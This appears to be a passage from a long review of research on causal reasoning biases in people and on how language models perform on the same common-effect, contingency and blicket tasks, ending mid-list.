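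An earlier experiment supports the idea that people favour states with everything present or absent. In *Beyond Markov*, Rehder (2016) taught 96 students networks of five variables, including one in which a cause had two effects, each with a further effect of its own. Students who knew that the original cause was present rated one immediate effect about 15 points more likely when the other was present, although the other should have made no difference once the cause was known. This violation of independence was about as large for the two remote effects, and it stayed the same size when students also knew the state of both immediate effects, so that three known variables stood between the remote ones. If people's mistake were to let information pass through a variable that should block it, the violation should have shrunk with distance.

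Preventive links tested the sampler harder because they change which states fit the network. Suppose low interest rates cause small trade deficits but prevent high retirement savings. Low rates then fit with small deficits and normal savings, and normal rates fit with normal deficits and high savings. A sampler that starts from these two states should make small deficits and high savings seem to exclude each other. Rehder and Davis found this reversal in the experiment with 72 students described earlier. When both links were preventive, the violation returned to its usual direction, also as predicted, though it looked smaller.

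In Rehder's 2024 experiments, which extended the test to chains and common-effect structures, the sampler again did better than the correct causal model. The comparison used AIC, a score that penalises extra adjustable numbers and is lower for a better model. The sampler's average AIC was 115.9 against the causal model's 124.5 for the common cause, 129.4 against 135.9 for the chain, and 130.3 against 138.4 for the common effect.

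Rehder's 2025 experiment tested a prediction that violations would disappear. In the two preventive versions of its four-variable network, one of the links into the last variable made that variable less likely. The first cause then pushed the last variable up by one route and down by the other, so no state fitted all four links. Rehder reasoned that people would have no favoured starting point and would begin anywhere, which removes the bias. (The article prints the predicted inequality for the all-positive network backwards, but its text makes the intended direction clear.)

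The violation was 9.6 points without a preventive link and 2.5 with one, a statistically reliable difference (p = 0.004). The evidence that it vanished completely is weaker. Fewer than 30 students saw each preventive version, and the data favoured "no violation" over "some violation" by a little under three to one. A sampler with a random starting point described 59 and 74 per cent of these students better than one with the usual starting points, but their average scores differed by only 0.3. The correct causal model scored slightly better than either sampler.

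### Deadlines and extreme answers

If the errors come from taking too few samples, they should get worse when people have less time. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* reports two experiments that tested this. Participants learned three causal networks (a chain, a common cause and a common effect) from descriptions and 32 sample cases, then answered 27 questions about each network under deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds.

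Shorter deadlines made people less accurate. In the first experiment, their answers were on average 12.6 points from the correct ones with 20 seconds and 14.5 points with 6 seconds. But Markov violations did not increase. For the chain and the common cause, the data favoured no effect of the deadline on these violations by more than 100 to 1. Explaining away was equally absent at every deadline. Ruling out one cause should have raised the estimate of the other by 28.6 points, but raised it by 0.5. Confirming one cause should have lowered the estimate of the other by 11.4 points, but the average rose by about 5. A second experiment, conducted online, had broadly similar results.

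The extra inaccuracy seems to have come from conservative answers, meaning answers too close to 50 per cent. People were also least confident in these answers, whereas confidence had no consistent relation to Markov violations or explaining away. This suggests that conservatism has a separate origin. Like Rehder's earlier test with deadlines, the result is also hard to reconcile with the view that the associative bias is a hasty rule of thumb. One possible explanation, which Rehder had suggested, is that associative answers come so easily that extra time doesn't displace them.

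These experiments were small, and they excluded 35 of the 78 participants because their answers were, on average, more than 18 points from the correct ones. Anyone who answered 50 per cent to every question would have been about that far off. The finding is therefore about people who did fairly well at the task.

The sampler has another problem that average ratings don't show. To judge how likely one effect is when its cause is present and the other effect is absent, the sampler needs to visit two states, one with the effect and one without it. Kolvoort, Temme and van Maanen (2023), in *The Bayesian Mutation Sampler Explains Distributions of Causal Judgments*, simulated runs of twelve states and found that only 18 per cent of them visited both. A run that visits neither defaults to an answer of 50 per cent, and a run that visits only one gives 0 or 100 per cent, answers that real participants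 rarely give.

The Bayesian version of the sampling model adds a prior, an expectation about the answer that the person holds before sampling. It does this by adding the same number of imaginary visits, β, to each of the two states. If the sampler has visited one state three times and the other never, the original model predicts an answer of 100 per cent. With β = 1, the predicted answer becomes (3 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 80 per cent. The Bayesian version described the data from the time-pressure experiments better in 83 per cent of comparisons.

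The prior also changes the explanation of the errors. The median run in the fitted model was about 45 states, and in Davis and Rehder's own calculations the starting point had little influence left after 32. But the prior can produce Markov violations by itself, because it has the most influence on states that the sampler seldom visits. In the common-cause network of these experiments, an effect has a probability of 0.75 when its cause is present, whether or not the other effect is. An unbiased sample of 45 states would contain about 17 with both the cause and the other effect, and about six with the cause but not the other effect. With the median β of 1.45, the estimated probability becomes 0.71 when the other effect is present and 0.66 when it is absent. The same caution about small samples would therefore make people treat the effects as linked, even if their starting points were unbiased.

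Kolvoort and colleagues also estimated the length of the run at each deadline. The medians were 40, 46 and 50 states for deadlines of 6, 9 and 20 seconds. The theory predicts this order, but the differences were not statistically reliable. Perhaps people stop after a similar number of states however long they have. That would reconcile the sampler with the time-pressure results, but it would also remove one of the clearest ways to test it.

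### Reasoning well about a different model

The Markov condition applies to the causal diagram in a person's head, which may contain more than the experimenter drew. *Structured Correlation from the Causal Background* (Mayrhofer, Goodman and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of a café where the wireless transmitter is on but six computers in a row fail to connect. Most people would expect a seventh to fail too. If the transmitter acted on each computer separately and nothing else mattered, the six failures would be irrelevant once you knew that the transmitter was on. But something unseen may be blocking all the connections, in which case the failures are good evidence that the seventh will fail. Trying the seventh seems more worthwhile if it is a Mac and the first six were PCs.

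They tested this with 60 students and a story about aliens. One alien, Gonz, could transmit its thoughts of food to five receivers, though it sometimes failed. The receivers were green or yellow, and the instructions did not explain whether colour mattered. Students estimated how often one receiver would be thinking of food, given what all the other aliens were thinking. When Gonz was thinking of food, the students' estimates also depended on the other receivers, which is a Markov violation. Receivers of the same colour as the target explained 3.4 times as much of the variation in the estimates as those of the other colour. When Gonz was not thinking of food, the other receivers made no detectable difference. These results fit a hidden factor that blocks transmission, because there is nothing to block when Gonz isn't transmitting.

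An engineer could reason the same way about the expired certificate that breaks both logins and payments. If logins still work, perhaps the servers are not checking certificates, in which case payments probably work too.

Beliefs about mechanisms can have a similar effect. Park and Sloman showed people machines with three components joined by lines of either the same colour or different colours. Markov violations were significantly larger when the colours matched. Marchant, Quillien and Chaigneau (2023), in *Uncertainty can explain apparent mistakes in causal reasoning*, suggest that people who think two links work the same way treat evidence that one is strong as evidence about the other. The sampler does not directly account for the effect of the lines' colour or the aliens' colour.

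Marchant and his co-authors propose a more general defence. A rational person who doubts the experimenter's description should allow for other models, and an average over several models need not satisfy the Markov condition even if each model does. In their version, either the experimenter's network is right, or the variables are unrelated and all eight states are equally likely. The best fit to the time-pressure data gave the experimenter's network a probability of 0.59.

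For the chain or the common cause, this mixture gives an outer variable a probability of 0.67 when the middle variable and the other outer variable are both present, and 0.60 when only the middle variable is present. The experimenter's network gives 0.75 in both cases. For the common effect, the mixture gives one cause a probability of 0.71 when the other is absent and 0.56 when it is present. The experimenter's network gives 1.00 and 0.60, so explaining away is much weaker in the mixture. The mixture was closer than the correct model to the answers of 40 of the 43 participants. Marchant and colleagues concede that 0.59 is a low level of trust in the experimenter, and that inattention or random answers may have lowered it.

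These defences explain less of the evidence about independent causes. Rehder pointed out in 2016 that a hidden condition which disables causal links cannot explain why people expect two independent causes to occur together, because it affects only what the causes do. The two-model mixture does not explain this either. Both of its possibilities give each cause a base rate of 0.5 and no connection to the other, so it predicts no link, yet the participants whose data it was fitted to treated the causes as linked. A hidden common cause would explain the link. For example, a rushed release could lead to both a bad configuration and an expired certificate. Rehder and Burnett had made this assumption in 2005 for features of a category, such as the traits of an animal species. Rehder objected that the economic and meteorological variables in later experiments were not features of a category. This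 removes the reason for assuming a shared cause, but participants may still have assumed one.

Preventive links help to separate the theories, though the reversed violations do not. Suppose again that low interest rates cause small deficits and prevent high savings. Seeing low rates and high savings together suggests that interest rates aren't having their usual effects, which makes small deficits less likely. The sampler, a hidden disabling condition and plain doubt about the network all predict this reversal. The 2025 experiment is more informative because the first cause made both of its effects more likely in every version, and only a later link changed. If people were assuming a condition that disabled the first cause's links, or doubting those links, the usual violation should have appeared every time. The sampler correctly predicted that it would disappear, so this small experiment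 is some of the best evidence for the sampler.

Marko Tešić, Alice Liefgreen and David Lagnado (2020) offered an explanation specific to weak explaining away in *The propensity interpretation of probability and diagnostic split in explaining away*. They suggested that people interpret a probability as a propensity, a physical system's tendency to produce an outcome. A fair coin's tendency to land heads does not change when someone sees how it landed. Similarly, a person who takes "30 per cent" to describe how error-prone the configuration process is would see no reason to change it on finding an expired certificate. Tešić and his co-authors also proposed that people divide the probability among the possible causes when they reason back from an effect. When they varied the causes' base rates and how well the propensity interpretation suited the causes, the shortfall in explaining away followed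 the pattern they expected. But a fixed tendency would not explain Markov violations, since it should not change when an unrelated cause is present.

Whether the answers are errors therefore depends on what people had reason to believe. People who have read only a few sentences about an unfamiliar economy can reasonably suspect hidden factors, so part of the measured violation may not be a mistake. That defence is weaker for Rottman and Hastie's students, who were told to ignore other variables and were paid for accuracy. Reversed explaining away is even harder to defend, because Marchant and colleagues' mixture predicts a weak effect in the right direction, while the answers they modelled showed an effect in the wrong direction.

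### What to expect of a system trained on human text

None of these theories is about language models, so what follows is inference. A language model learns from text that includes both people's everyday judgements about causes and textbook explanations of how to make such judgements correctly. It could learn the pattern of people's answers without having the mental process that produces it.

If the sampling theory is right about people, their errors come from a limit on how many cases they consider. A language model may not have that limit. If it can work through the probabilities, the theory gives no reason to expect the same errors, though the model might still imitate those in its training text. If a model does reason by something like sampling, its errors should shrink as it considers more cases, and its Markov violations should reverse or disappear with the same preventive links that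 have this effect in people.

The hidden-cause and mechanism theories predict that subject matter will affect these judgments. Text about the world often describes faults with a common cause and conditions that disable several things at once. A model that has learned these patterns should link supposedly independent variables more when they have familiar names, such as interest rates and savings, than when they have meaningless labels. If the links come from doubt about the description, they should weaken when the prompt gives the probabilities and rules out other causes.

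The propensity theory instead predicts weak explaining away and no Markov violations. A language model that had learned to use probabilities this way should explain away less when the wording presents a cause's probability as a stable tendency, such as a machine's failure rate, than when it presents the same number as uncertainty about something that has already happened.

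## The same tasks given to language models

Hanna Dettki, a researcher at New York University, and several co-authors gave Rehder and Waldmann's common-effect questions to language models in three studies. They tested four models in February 2025, about thirty models and settings in December 2025, and more than twenty models under eight conditions in February 2026. Most of the newer models explained away more than people did and treated independent causes as independent. Unlike people, they also answered as if the causes in the description were almost the only ones.

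### The prompts and the eleven questions

All three studies compare the models with the same 48 undergraduates, who read a description of the causes and saw no sample cases. A model received the whole lesson and one question in a single prompt. In the sociology version, the lesson was that high urbanisation causes high socio-economic mobility, because big cities offer opportunities, and that low interest in religion also causes high mobility, because people without religious restraint accumulate wealth. The prompt then gave an observation, for example that a society had low mobility and low urbanisation. The model had to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was that the society had low interest in religion.

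The students saw a diagram and answered by moving a slider that started at 50, while the models had only text and typed a number. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where they could. The eleven questions are the eight kinds of rating described earlier, plus three about how likely one cause is when the effect is absent.

Dettki and colleagues left out base rates and causal strengths on purpose. Without these numbers, people with no training can answer too, and the answers show what each person or model assumed. An earlier benchmark, CLADDER, supplies all the probabilities and tests whether a model can apply the rules of statistics to them. Its questions need college-level training, and it has no human results for comparison.

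### Four models in February 2025

In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Brenden Lake, Charley Wu and Bob Rehder tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Google's Gemini Pro. All four models rated the effect as more likely when more causes were present, so their answers reflected the basic point that causes produce their effects. On the other questions, the models split into two pairs. The rank correlation in the table measures how closely the order of a model's answers matched the order of people's answers, with 1 for identical orders.

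| | Rank correlation with people | Link between the causes, effect unknown | Explaining away | Correlation with best-fitting causal Bayes net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | Positive, stronger than people's | Reversed | 0.73 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.37 | Positive, stronger than people's | Reversed | 0.67 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.63 | Close to none | Stronger than people's | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | Slightly negative | Strongest | 0.88 |
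| People | – | Positive | Weak | 0.78 |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro therefore showed the associative bias more strongly than the students did. They rated one cause as more likely when the other was present, even after the effect had occurred. GPT-4o made a small error in the opposite direction, rating one cause as less likely when the other was present, even with no information about the effect.

The paper is inconsistent about how well the better pair, GPT-4o and Claude, did. In the abstract, the researchers write that both models showed explaining away, but in the discussion they write that both did so "at least partially". They also write that every model departed from independence, Claude the least, but elsewhere that Claude treated the causes as uncorrelated. A small departure by Claude would fit both statements.

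The researchers also fitted the mutation sampler, the theory that people imagine a short series of concrete cases, starting from everything present or everything absent. It fitted the two associative models clearly better than the plain causal Bayes net did. The AIC score, where lower is better, fell from 137.2 to 128.1 for GPT-3.5 and from 145.6 to 137.3 for Gemini Pro. It fell by only about 1.4 for people and 0.4 for Claude, and did not improve for GPT-4o. The best-fitting series was 2.2 cases long for GPT-3.5, 3.7 for people and 5.2 for GPT-4o.

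This is weak evidence that any language model samples imagined cases. A short run of the sampler pulls answers towards states where all the variables agree, so it will fit any associative reasoner better, whatever produces the association. None of the three studies used preventive links, which would be a sharper test because the sampler predicts that they reverse or remove the Markov violation.

Models also seemed to draw on prior knowledge of the subjects. When the researchers let the two causes differ in strength, the fitted strengths differed by 0.12 for the average student and by at least 0.45 for every model, on a scale from −3 to 3. A model's training data may well have included the claim that religion declines as cities grow, which would be a legitimate reason to link urbanisation with low interest in religion. But the researchers reversed the direction of each variable in other versions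 of the prompt, so the effect of such knowledge should largely cancel out in the averages, which makes it a poor explanation for the strong positive link in GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro.

### Twenty-one models by late 2025

The later results cover models from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025. The fullest account is a master's thesis by Dettki (2025), *Reasoning Strategies and Robustness in Language Models*. The thesis and the February 2026 paper have matching p-values for differences between subject areas. These two and the December workshop paper appear to describe largely the same runs, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

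In the workshop paper, Dettki counts 27 of 30 models as explaining away and 24 of 30 as doing so more than people. Some models are counted more than once, because GPT-5 and its smaller versions, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, each appear at three or four levels of reasoning effort, which is how much the model works on a problem before it answers. The thirtieth line in the ranking seems to be the students themselves. That leaves 21 models in 29 settings, and 23 or 24 of those settings explained away more than people when the models had to answer with a number alone.

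Five settings ranked below people: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano at minimal effort, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All five use small or old models, and GPT-5 nano had almost no time to reason.

Markov violations were rarer. When models answered with only a number, Dettki found eight cases above the 0.05 threshold. Four models had a larger violation than the students' 0.10: Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The typical violation across models was 0.01. Dettki also reports that 94 per cent of models met the threshold, but this overstates how well the models did, because a model counted if it met the threshold in at least one condition.

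The comparison depends on how much the students explained away, but the papers report different figures. In the workshop paper, Dettki gives the human score as −0.00 in one sentence and 0.09 in another. It is 0.099 in the thesis and about 0.1 in the 2026 paper. All these figures describe the same 48 students, so the zero is almost certainly an error. A score of 0.10 also fits Rehder and Waldmann's finding that students given only a description explained away least.

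The newest models' answers closely matched people's overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the students' answers, which Dettki considers about the highest possible given how much the students varied. A model can reach this level without sharing people's biases, because the correlation depends mostly on large differences between answers, such as whether the effect is more likely with two causes than with none. The biases appear as modest differences within two small groups of questions.

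Two models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, gave number-only answers about economics, weather and society in both the first study and the later ones. Their correlation with people's answers was higher in the later studies, rising from 0.63 to 0.78 for GPT-4o and from 0.46 to 0.68 for GPT-3.5. The later prompts included a reminder that "each of the causes can bring about the effect independently", which is missing from the example prompt in the first paper. The reminder may have helped, but newer versions of the models or a different way of averaging could also explain the rise.

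### How much room models leave for other causes

To find the assumptions implied by each model's answers, Dettki and colleagues searched for the base rate, causal strengths and leak that made the noisy-OR formula best match those answers. They then checked the fit by leaving out one question at a time, fitting the formula to the other ten and predicting the missing answer. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. R² was 0.937 for the students' answers, about the same as for the median model. It was 0.998 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 0.277 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

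In the thesis, Dettki calls reasoning "normative" when the formula fits it well. This means that one set of assumptions can account for all of a model's answers, though the assumptions may be wrong.

The fitted values for the students were a base rate of 0.53, a strength of 0.63 for each cause and a leak of 0.24. For Gemini 2.5 Pro they were 0.48, 0.98 and 0.002. The table shows the answers these values imply, on the 0 to 100 scale.

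| Question | Students' fitted values | Gemini 2.5 Pro's fitted values |
|---|---|---|
| Effect, neither cause present | 24 | 0 |
| Effect, one cause present | 72 | 98 |
| Effect, both causes present | 90 | 100 |
| One cause, effect unknown, whatever the other cause | 53 | 48 |
| One cause, effect and other cause present | 58 | 49 |
| One cause, effect present, other cause unknown | 65 | 66 |
| One cause, effect present, other cause absent | 77 | 100 |
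| One cause, effect absent, whatever the other cause | 29 | 2 |

Gemini's column is close to what follows logically if the effect occurs exactly when at least one cause does and each cause has a 50% chance of occurring. This is a closed-world reading, which treats the named causes as the only ones. The students' column implies roughly a one-in-four chance of the effect when neither cause is present. The difference matters most when someone has ruled out one cause of an observed effect, because the other cause is then certain under Gemini's assumptions but only likely under the students'.

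The researchers summarise this with an index, the average causal strength minus the leak. They call it leak-adjusted determinacy in the thesis and background-adjusted causal strength in the 2026 paper. It is 1 for a fully closed world with causes that never fail, and it falls as the leak rises or the causes weaken. The table gives the fitted values for number-only answers, as well as the index for answers where the model wrote out its reasoning first.

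| | Leak | Average strength | Index | Index with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| o3 | 0.11 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.39 | – |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
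| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.54 | 0.41 | −0.13 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal effort | 0.48 | 0.23 | −0.25 | 0.13 |

With number-only answers, 22 of the 29 settings had a higher index than people. (Dettki's text gives the human index as about 0.45, but the fitted values give 0.39. The count is the same either way.) The seven settings with a lower index include all five that explained away less than people did. The formula fits several of these models badly, and a negative index means that the effect seems more likely to occur by itself than a cause is to produce it, so a high leak in these models is not a sign of healthy doubt about hidden causes.

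Newer models did not always allow less for unlisted causes. Claude Opus 4.1 came out six months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had a much higher leak, not far below the students'. Reasoning effort had a clearer influence. GPT-5 nano's index rose from −0.25 at minimal effort to 0.51 at low, 0.74 at medium and 0.83 at high effort, and its R² rose from 0.47 to 0.98. More reasoning made this model's answers more consistent and brought them closer to what would be expected if the listed causes were the only ones.

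### Meaningless names, irrelevant text and written reasoning

If a model scores well because it knows about interest rates or cities, its scores should drop when that knowledge doesn't help. To test this, Dettki and colleagues replaced each variable's name with a random string of ten characters. The prompts now stated, for instance, that high u8jzPde0Ig causes weak epfJBd0Kh8, without explaining the mechanism.

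Most models did about as well with random strings as with the familiar subjects. The share that explained away more than people was 80 per cent with random strings and 79 per cent with the familiar subjects. However, Claude 3.5 Haiku became much less consistent, with its R² falling from 0.69 to 0.37, and GPT-4.1's leak rose from 0.02 to 0.18. The theories that explain people's Markov violations by hidden causes or shared mechanisms predict stronger links between variables with familiar names, but the models showed no general tendency of that kind.

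Dettki and colleagues also compared the three familiar subjects with each other. They found no statistically reliable differences in any model, which seems to contradict the first study's evidence that models used prior knowledge. However, their test compared the overall distribution of a model's answers in each subject, and a model could answer particular questions quite differently without changing that distribution much. Subject matter evidently affected at least one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose correlation with people was 0.82 in economics and 0.64 in weather, with confidence intervals far apart.

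Adding irrelevant text, either "lorem ipsum" filler or sentences from another subject, impaired the models' reasoning more. In a weather prompt, for example, the explanation of how air pressure affects humidity might be followed by a sentence saying that lost manufacturing jobs reduce retirement savings. With the added text, many models explained away less, and Markov violations became more common, though still less common than in people. When the prompts used random strings as names, the share of models that explained away more than people fell from 80 per cent without the added text to 64 per cent with it. Part of that drop may come from the choice of models, because only 14 settings received both random strings and added text, compared with 30 for random strings alone.

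The effect of added text varied widely between models. With the familiar subjects and number-only answers, R² fell from 0.96 to 0.85 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 0.63 to 0.39 for GPT-4, barely changed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and rose from 0.90 to 0.98 for Claude Sonnet 4.

Chain-of-thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, reversed much of the decline. When the prompts contained added text, it raised R² to 0.97 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.91 for GPT-4. With the original prompts, it helped weak models most, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with people's answers from 0.34 to 0.85. Every model tested this way explained away to some extent. A few results got worse, including Claude 3.5 Haiku's Markov violation.

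The strongest models gained little from chain-of-thought prompting. One likely reason is that reasoning models such as o3 work through a problem internally even when asked for only a number, so the prompt mainly changes what they write down.

Written reasoning also changed how much models allowed for other causes. It raised the index for models that had started low and lowered it for most that had started high. Values ranged from −0.25 to 0.98 without written reasoning and from 0.13 to 0.88 with it. GPT-5 at minimal effort fell from 0.63 to 0.37, slightly below the value for people. Perhaps a model that spells out the problem is more likely to mention that something else could produce the effect. Dettki suggests examining the written explanations to see whether models consider such causes.

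When Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 wrote out their reasoning about random strings with added filler, their fitted leak rose above 0.99. This extreme value probably reflects a technical failure. The thesis has no R² for either model in that condition, so there may have been too few usable answers to fit the formula.

The tests of irrelevant text are mild compared with what a model would face in real records. Average prompt lengths in the eight conditions ranged from 134 to 534 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A single incident can produce logs thousands of times longer. The distracting parts of a log are also harder to dismiss than a sentence about retirement savings in a question about the weather, because they are usually about the system under investigation.

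### Whether the models reason better than people

The results in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us? Even Better?* are fairly good evidence that language models do better than people on Markov violations. The students linked two causes that nothing in the description connected, and most recent models did not. Even here, whether linking the causes is an error depends on how one reads the prompt. The reminder that each cause can bring about the effect independently describes how the causes act, but it does not rule out a hidden common cause. A person who suspected one could link the causes without breaking any rule stated in the prompt.

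The case is weaker for explaining away, because the correct amount depends on what the reasoner has assumed. The students' fitted values imply a score of 0.19, but they scored 0.10, so they explained away too little even by their own assumptions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fitted values imply 0.51, which is 0.41 above the students' actual score. About 0.32 of that gap comes from different assumptions about strengths, leak and base rates, and only about 0.09 comes from the students' failure to follow their own assumptions through. This calculation is rough because the fitted values are partly based on the same answers, but it suggests that most of the models' apparent advantage reflects different assumptions about the situation.

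High scores are even less informative at the top of the ranking. When causes never fail and the leak is zero, the explaining-away score is 1 minus the base rate of the cause. A model that assumes a base rate of 0.4 will score 0.6, and one that assumes 0.5 will score 0.5, though both have reasoned perfectly. GPT-4o, which ranked near the top, had a fitted base rate of 0.41, compared with 0.48 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

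A closed-world reading is not necessarily a mistake, since the prompts left open whether other causes exist. Using only the causes provided makes sense if the task is a logic puzzle, but someone who reads it as a description of an economy should expect many others. Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that this ambiguity may have affected people and models differently, which could explain part of the gap between them. They also warn that rule-like reasoning may fail where uncertainty is unavoidable, as it usually is in an investigation. None of the three studies tested whether models can switch between the two readings by adding a sentence to the prompt that confirms or excludes other causes.

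The students' leak may partly reflect how they used the slider rather than what they believed. The slider started at 50, and people tend to give answers closer to the middle than they should. A student who thought the effect impossible without a cause, but moved the slider only halfway from 50 to 0, would answer 25, close to the students' fitted value of 24. The same habit would produce an answer of 75 when both causes were present, but the fitted value there is 90, so conservative answers can explain some of the leak but probably not all of it. The first study raised the same concern about the slider, because the students' average answers covered 66 points of the scale while every model's covered at least 78.

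The models may also have learned to solve such problems from their training data. Rehder and Waldmann's article had been public for years when these models were trained, and textbooks use explaining away as a standard example. The random strings make it unlikely that models remembered answers about interest rates, but a model could still recognise a familiar type of problem, and Dettki notes that developers may have trained some models on puzzles with nonsense names. A pattern learned from textbooks would still be useful to an auditor model if the model also applied it to incidents that didn't look like textbook problems, but these tasks cannot show whether it would.

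All the later tests also used a single structure, the common effect. The three studies did not test models on chains or common-cause structures, where people's Markov violations are well documented. According to *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Keshmirian and colleagues had used these structures in 2024, but to measure how strongly people and models think one event causes another. People gave the highest ratings when the cause was the middle link of a chain, and lower ones when it had two effects or when the cause and effect stood alone. In a causal Bayes net, the strength of a link does not depend on what else the diagram contains, so this looks like another human bias. The models reproduced it only at a sufficiently high temperature. Dettki's studies report results at temperature zero, where answers vary least, so they might miss human-like patterns that appear when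 a model's output is more random.

The human data are also limited. The 48 students answered only the original questions, and nobody has given people the versions with random strings or irrelevant text. Those versions might distract people either more or less than they distract the models.

The newest models in these studies date from August 2025, and all of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The studies include none of the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, and no models with downloadable weights. The improvement between GPT-3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro makes it unlikely that the old associative errors have returned in newer models on such simple tasks. It is much weaker evidence about the closed-world reading, on which Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro already differed widely.

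## Tests in which models must learn causes from data

In the collider studies, the prompt stated what caused what. An investigator is seldom told this, and must work out from records or experiments which events matter and how they combine. Researchers have tested this ability by giving models lists of cases to judge, or by letting them experiment to learn how a simple machine works or to find a hidden rule about numbers.

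### Seeing an effect where there is none

Psychologists study the illusion of causality, a belief in a causal link that the evidence does not support, with the contingency judgement task. People see 20 to 100 cases, each with or without a supposed cause and an outcome, and then rate how effective the cause is from 0 to 100. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave this task to language models as lists of medical records. Their example list has 32 patients:

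| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| Did not take it | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The recovery rate is the same in both groups, so nothing here suggests that the medicine works. It's easy to see why someone might think otherwise, because 13 of the 16 patients who recovered had taken it. But so had 13 of the 16 who did not recover. (The article's own summary of this example gives a recovery rate of 80 per cent in both groups. The patients it lists give 50, and there is no difference either way.)

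The researchers generated 1,000 such lists for 100 pairs of treatments and conditions. Some pairs were real, such as paracetamol and fever, and some came from alternative medicine. Others were invented, such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn", or had bare labels such as "Medicine Y". The model played a doctor or a medical researcher and had to answer with only a number.

| | Average rating | Share of zeros |
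|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Carro and colleagues count any rating above zero as an illusion, and by that standard all three models had one. The standard is strict because a model can err only upwards on a scale that starts at zero, and the researchers acknowledge that a model which avoids extreme numbers would look biased. Claude and Gemini both had a median rating of 50. The prompt defined 50 as "quite effective", but many people would use the middle of a scale to mean "can't tell". No people took the same test, so nobody knows how they would have done with this wording.

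When the list of patients is short, the right answer is slightly above zero. Only six patients in the example went without the medicine, too few to rule out a real benefit. Someone who had no prior view of the recovery rate with or without the medicine, and who counted any harmful effect as zero, should expect the medicine to raise the recovery rate by about 8 percentage points.

None of this explains an average of 76. Medical knowledge does not explain it either, because the models gave slightly higher ratings to invented and unlabelled treatments than to real ones. They may have reported how many of the treated patients recovered and ignored the untreated ones, which is the mistake the task is designed to detect. An investigator would make the same mistake by listing every outage that followed a configuration change without counting the changes that were not followed by an outage.

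### Machines that need one object or two

The blicket task comes from research on children. A machine lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Under an OR rule any one blicket is enough, and under an AND rule all of them must be on the machine together. The player tries different combinations of objects to find out which are blickets.

*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a text game with four or eight objects, two of them blickets. A model could make up to 32 moves, each putting one object on the machine or taking one off, and learned after each move whether the light was on. It then had to identify the blickets. With eight objects, there are 256 possible sets of blickets and two possible rules, which makes 512 hypotheses. For comparison, the researchers wrote a program that always chose the move expected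 to give the most information. It solved every game, taking an average of 12.7 moves under the AND rule and 14.6 under the OR rule, so the AND rule is not inherently harder to discover.

The language models nevertheless did worse under the AND rule than under the OR rule, and worse with eight objects than with four. By the end of its eight-object games, GPT-4o had eliminated 99.9 per cent of the hypotheses under the OR rule and 92.4 per cent under the AND rule. About 40 hypotheses remained under the AND rule, while random moves left only about 64. DeepSeek's reasoning model left about as many as random moves did.

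Poor choice of tests explains only part of this. All the models did better under the AND rule when GX-Chen and colleagues gave them the program's record of moves, which ruled out every hypothesis but one. However, only DeepSeek's reasoning model came close to a perfect score. GPT-4o still did worse under the AND rule than under the OR rule, although the evidence left only one possible hypothesis in both cases. DeepSeek's model could apparently interpret good evidence but not gather it, whereas GPT-4o had trouble with both.

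Adults have a similar preference for OR rules. In an older experiment that GX-Chen and colleagues repeated on models, the player first sees evidence about which kind of rule the machine follows, then sees three new objects, A, B and C. Object A does nothing by itself. The light comes on when A and C are both on the machine, but nobody tries C without A. Either C is the only blicket, or both are blickets and the machine needs them together. A player who has just watched the machine follow an AND rule should conclude that A is a blicket. Four-year-olds tend to do so, but adults and most of the models tend to conclude that A is not a blicket.

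A player who has seen no evidence about the rule may reasonably guess OR if most causes they have met work alone. Preferring OR becomes a mistake when the player has good evidence of an AND rule, and the mistake is clearer still when the evidence rules out OR.

The preference also affected how long models kept exploring. They generally tried fewer combinations under the OR rule. Children, by contrast, explored both kinds of machine about equally in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), averaging 12.45 actions for AND machines and 12.39 for OR machines. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini eliminated hypotheses more slowly under the AND rule at high reasoning effort than at lower settings. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning may amplify a preference the model already has, or that developers had trained these models too narrowly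 on other kinds of problem.

Their remedy makes the model write down its alternatives:

1. The model writes a number of different hypotheses, from 16 to 96, as short computer programs.
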